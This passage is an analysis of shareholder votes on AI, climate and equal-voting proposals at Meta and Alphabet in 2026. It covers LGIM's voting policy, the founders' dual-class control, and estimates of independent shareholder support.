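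| Meta, 2026 | Report on meeting climate commitments as AI's energy demand grows | For | About 6.9% |
| Alphabet 5, 2026 | Report on meeting climate commitments as AI's energy demand grows | Not found | 7.35% |
| Meta, 2026 | Board oversight of data protection in AI chatbots | Not found | Not found |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI development and deployment | Not found | Not found |

The Meta proposal received about 343 million votes in favour and 4.61 billion against. *Pension savers left wanting more from tech giants following recent AGM results*, a statement from the British online pension provider PensionBee, puts support at "around 7%" and attributes the result largely to the founders' extra votes.

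LGIM probably supported Alphabet's proposal as well. The request was almost the same as Meta's, and LGIM backed 77% of environmental shareholder proposals in North America in the second quarter of 2024, when most American companies hold their meetings. But it has treated near-identical proposals differently before, as it did with misinformation at Microsoft, and Alphabet's stricter electricity target might have given it a reason to do so again. Five managers, including Comgest and Mirabaud, told PRI before the meeting that they would vote for Alphabet's proposal. LGIM wasn't one of them, but it usually announces votes on its own blog, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

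The earlier proposal at Meta was more demanding. As worded in PRI's *Report on climate transition plan (1.5C aligned) at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, it called for a plan that "results in new renewable energy capacity", or in other emissions cuts at least equivalent to the energy demand of the expanded data centres. The 2026 filers asked only for an explanation, and support roughly doubled. The softer wording may have helped. LGIM made a similar point about a 2023 climate proposal that won 36.4% support at the Japanese utility Kansai Electric Power, describing it as a request for disclosure "rather than micromanagement of company strategy". But Meta's data-centre plans also grew between the two votes, which could explain some of the increase in support.

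### Other AI proposals and the US rules

LGIM's vote on AI oversight at Alphabet would be the most useful of the missing votes. LGIM said it opposed the 2024 amendment because the existing board structure was adequate. That reason would be harder to give after the change to the charters, and a vote in favour would suggest that LGIM had noticed the change.

The chatbot proposal at Meta also fits LGIM's policies, which treat privacy as a human rights issue. In PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, the filers cite research on Americans' views of data privacy and a *Wall Street Journal* report about sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots. LGIM previously supported requests about AI and data at Microsoft and Apple, so a vote for this proposal seems more likely than not.

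Changes in US rules may have kept some AI proposals off the 2026 ballots, but they can't explain the whole decline in proposals. In November 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals for the coming season. A company could then exclude a proposal on its own judgement and risk a lawsuit from the filer. Social proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were already declining, though. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* describes a decline from 2024 to 2026 as part of a market-wide trend over several years. Companies still have to notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal, so those notices would show whether Alphabet or Meta excluded any on AI.

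In 2024, under the older system, LGIM co-filed its McDonald's proposal for a second time, after the first attempt had won 18% support. The SEC's staff let McDonald's leave it off the ballot, a ruling that LGIM said companies can get when they have substantially done what the filers want. LGIM disagreed that McDonald's had done so, and voted instead for a related proposal from a group of Benedictine nuns, which reached the ballot.

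Another American change affects investors' meetings with companies more than their votes. According to a pension document published by Shropshire Council, an English local authority, new SEC guidance makes it easier for regulators to treat routine engagement as an attempt to control a company, which means more paperwork for large investors. The rules apply to investors with more than 5% of a company's shares. LGIM almost certainly holds much less than that of Alphabet or Meta, so the guidance is a bigger problem for BlackRock and Vanguard.

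The ordinary rule on repeat proposals may matter more for the energy campaign. The 3.25% vote at Meta was below the 5% a subject needs on its first vote to be put forward again. If that vote was recent enough to count, Meta could have tried to exclude the 2026 proposal as a repeat, but it either thought the two requests were too different or chose not to try. If the SEC or a court treated them as the same subject, the threshold after the second vote would be 15%. That is more than twice what the filers won in May, so Meta could refuse to print a third version.

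## Vote counts and founders' control

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others. The founders own most of the shares with extra votes, so they can defeat any shareholder proposal, no matter how LGIM and other outside investors vote.

Meta's Class A shares, which trade on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chair and chief executive, controls 99.8% of the Class B shares. This gives him 60.8% of the voting power with about 13.5% of all Meta's shares.

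Alphabet's Class A and Class B shares work the same way. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), so the two founders have a majority only when they vote together. Another 45% of Alphabet's shares are Class C, which carry no votes. The S&P 500 includes both Class A and Class C, so a fund that tracks it has a lot of money in Alphabet shares that it can't vote. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which lets it issue new stock every year without weakening the founders' control.

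The founders' share of the votes cast is higher than their share of total voting power, because many Class A holders don't vote. Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the combined for and against votes on the 2026 proposal about AI's energy demand.

### What independent shareholders wanted in 2024

Stewart and Meng calculated both raw support and adjusted support, which leaves out the votes of founders, executives, board members and strategic investors. Alphabet and Meta don't publish results by share class, so analysts have to assume how these insiders voted, usually that they voted all their shares with the board. If some insiders abstained or supported a proposal, independent support was lower than the estimate.

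| 2024 proposal | Raw support | Adjusted support | Raw divided by adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, misinformation | 17% | 54% | 31% |
| Meta, AI-driven advertising | 14% | 46% | 30% |
| Alphabet, misinformation | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Alphabet, AI-driven advertising | 19% | 48% | 40% |
| Alphabet, board oversight of AI | 7% | 19% | 37% |

The last column gives the independent shareholders' share of all votes cast. If every insider voted against a proposal, all the votes in favour came from independent shareholders. Raw support divides those votes by all votes cast, and adjusted support divides them by the independent votes cast. Dividing raw support by adjusted support therefore gives the independent shareholders' share, which is about 31% at Meta and 39% at Alphabet. The small differences between rows come from rounding.

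These shares are also the most a proposal could win without insiders' votes. If every independent shareholder who voted had backed the proposal for a misinformation report at Meta, it would still have lost by 31% to 69%.

Only Meta's misinformation proposal had majority support among independent shareholders, so it is the only one the founders could have blocked against the wishes of most other shareholders. The two advertising proposals and Alphabet's misinformation proposal fell a little short of a majority, and the proposal on board oversight, which LGIM opposed, fell far short.

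The misinformation proposal at Meta would also have failed with one vote per share. Insiders would have cast about 18% of the votes instead of 69%, and the independent shareholders' 54% support would have come to roughly 44% of the total.

The largest American managers had more effect on the proposals that narrowly missed a majority of the independent vote. BlackRock had voting power over about 143 million Meta shares in early 2024, equal to about 9% of the votes that shareholders other than Zuckerberg cast in 2026. If its share of the independent vote was similar at the 2024 meeting, its support would have raised the advertising proposal from 46% to about 55% of that vote. The proposal would still have failed, but Meta's board would have had to explain why it was ignoring most of its outside investors.

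LGIM has much less voting power. Both proxy statements list the known holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and LGIM isn't among them. Even a 5% holding of Meta's Class A shares would have accounted for only 2.2% of the votes cast on the 2026 energy proposal. For each 1% of the Class A shares that LGIM holds, its vote for a proposal adds about 0.4 percentage points to raw support and 1.4 points to independent support. That could be enough to return a proposal to the ballot if it is just short of the required support, but not enough to pass it.

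The founders' votes also count under the rule on repeat proposals. To reach its top threshold of 25%, filers must win about 81% of the independent vote at Meta and 64% at Alphabet. To reach the 15% threshold, they need about 48% at Meta and 38% at Alphabet. At Meta, the rule can therefore remove a proposal that most independent shareholders support, although it is meant to remove those that few shareholders want.

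### Independent support in 2026

Meta published exact counts for its 2026 meeting in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg had about 3,418.9 million votes. Subtracting them from the 4,612.5 million votes against the energy proposal leaves 1,193.7 million. The proposal received 342.6 million votes in favour, about 22% of everyone else's votes.

The assumption that Zuckerberg voted against is safe here, because almost all the Class B shares were present at the meeting, and the votes in favour and the abstentions were each far below his total.

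The estimate for Alphabet is less certain, because people who are neither directors nor executives own about 65 million of its Class B shares, which carry about 650 million votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from regulatory filings, assumes that all of these holders voted with the board, which means the energy proposal won about 23% of the remaining votes. If these holders are counted as independent shareholders instead, its support was about 20%. The lower estimate is probably better for comparison with 2024, because it implies that independent shareholders cast about 38% of the votes, close to the 39% implied by Stewart and Meng's figures. Excluding every Class B vote would reduce that share to 32%.

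The ranges for Alphabet in this table come from the same two assumptions.

| 2026 proposal | Raw support | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, one vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
| Meta, results by share class | 20.1% | 65% |
| Meta, AI data use | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, climate commitments and AI's energy demand | 6.9% | 22% |
| Meta, data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Alphabet, one vote per share | 31.2% | 83–96% |
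| Alphabet, AI data use | 12.3% | 33–38% |
| Alphabet, AI misinformation | 9.3% | 25–29% |
| Alphabet, climate commitments and AI's energy demand | 7.4% | 20–23% |
| Alphabet, AI oversight in a committee charter | 3.7% | 10–12% |
| Alphabet, water use and AI | 1.5% | 4–5% |

None of the AI proposals came near a majority of the independent vote. The conservative National Legal and Policy Center submitted the most popular one, on AI data use, which won about a third of the independent vote at each company.

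Independent support for similar requests at Alphabet has roughly halved since 2024. It fell from 46% to between 25% and 29% on misinformation, and from 19% to between 10% and 12% on putting AI oversight in a committee charter. The founders' share of the votes hardly changed over those two years, so other shareholders must have changed their minds, or fewer of them found the newer proposals persuasive. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board on AI oversight unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also mentions a worry that audit committees already have too much to do.

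### LGIM's policy on unequal votes

LGIM supports "one share, one vote", the principle that investors' control of a company should match their economic stake in it. In 2022 it wrote to more than 160 American companies with dual-class shares. LGIM's *Equal voting rights* (2022), a guide for boards published that October, gives such companies two ways to satisfy LGIM. They can announce a plan to retire the structure on a timetable they choose, or they can hold a vote at every annual meeting to find out whether the non-controlling shareholders want to keep it.

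These terms are fairly lenient, since a company could choose a distant date. LGIM said that from 2023 it would vote against the chair of any American company that did neither. It reported opposing the chair or another senior director at 265 companies that year. LGIM also objected to British regulatory proposals to make dual-class listings easier, and said it was disappointed when the regulator went ahead with them mostly unchanged.

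Alphabet and Meta don't appear to meet either of LGIM's conditions. Both boards opposed a 2026 proposal to phase out the extra votes within about seven years, and neither has offered the regular vote that LGIM wants. LGIM's policy is therefore to vote against Zuckerberg at Meta and John Hennessy, the chair of Alphabet's board. LGIM also says it will oppose any director who is both chair and chief executive, as Zuckerberg is.

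On the same principle, LGIM would support the proposals for equal votes. These are inferences from its policy rather than recorded votes. Its staff do make exceptions, as they did for Mastercard, but Mastercard's second class of shares carried no votes, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to Alphabet or Meta.

A vote against Zuckerberg can only be a protest, because he has enough votes to re-elect himself. In 2026 only about 21% of the votes cast by Meta's other shareholders went against him, even though about 85% supported equal voting. An estimated 40% to 46% of the independent vote went against Hennessy, though some of those investors may have had other complaints. *Voting on Voting Rights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) introduces a review of 31 large investors' policies, which range from general statements of support for equal votes to opposing the directors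 responsible at every board they sit on. LGIM falls between these, since it opposes directors only at the dual-class company itself.

### The argument over founder control

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets it and management "focus on the long term". It says studies have found that such structures don't hinder performance, and points out that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under stock exchange rules. Alphabet's board makes a similar case, citing strategic flexibility and other safeguards for shareholders.

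NorthStar Asset Management, the American investment firm whose pension plan filed the proposal at Meta, blames the structure for a series of governance failures. Its examples include a $190 million settlement over privacy and a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, when the company's spending on AI alarmed investors. The fall in value is weak evidence, because the board says shareholders benefit from a founder's ability to ignore nervous investors. Whether it was a failure depends on whether the spending pays off.

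The privacy case is more relevant to the AI proposals. A long view may help a company build products, but that doesn't justify letting it ignore other shareholders who ask for a report on the risks. The independence of Meta's directors only partly addresses this problem, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose them.

Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), which the pension manager issued before Meta's meeting, cites research showing that any early performance advantages of dual-class shares "fade rapidly". The research comes from a coalition that campaigns for equal votes, so it isn't neutral, but Meta's board doesn't name the studies it relies on. If the advantages do fade, a time limit makes sense, because founders would keep control for the years when it is most useful. NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026) asks for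 a phase-out within seven years, or another period that the board can justify. Meta has been public since 2012 and Google since 2004, both much longer than seven years.

Independent shareholders have wanted equal votes at Meta for years. The filers put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025. The founders' power to block proposals explains the defeat of the equal-vote proposal much better than it explains the defeat of most AI proposals.

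### Publishing results by share class

In 2026, the Illinois state treasurer and a fund run by Schroders filed a proposal for Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based American investors, published a letter to shareholders on the filers' behalf, stressing that the proposal would leave everyone's voting rights unchanged. An earlier version won 17.13% raw support, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, and the 2026 version won 20.1%.

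That is about 65% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg. Glass Lewis describes the support as a near-majority, perhaps because it counted all Class A shares, including those that weren't voted. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares, which puts support at about 45%. Both methods are reasonable, but they give results on opposite sides of 50%, which is a good reason to publish the official figures.

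Meta's board replied that it already discloses who owns the Class B shares, and that few dual-class companies publish separate results for each class. The first point is largely right. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, so anyone with the vote counts and the proxy statement can work out the split quite accurately. Railpen responds that official publication would make the board more accountable, because the board would find it harder to avoid discussing a result the company had announced itself.

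Investors would learn more from separate results at Alphabet, where estimates of independent support for equal voting range from 83% to 96% depending on who counts as an insider. But none of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot was a request for separate results.
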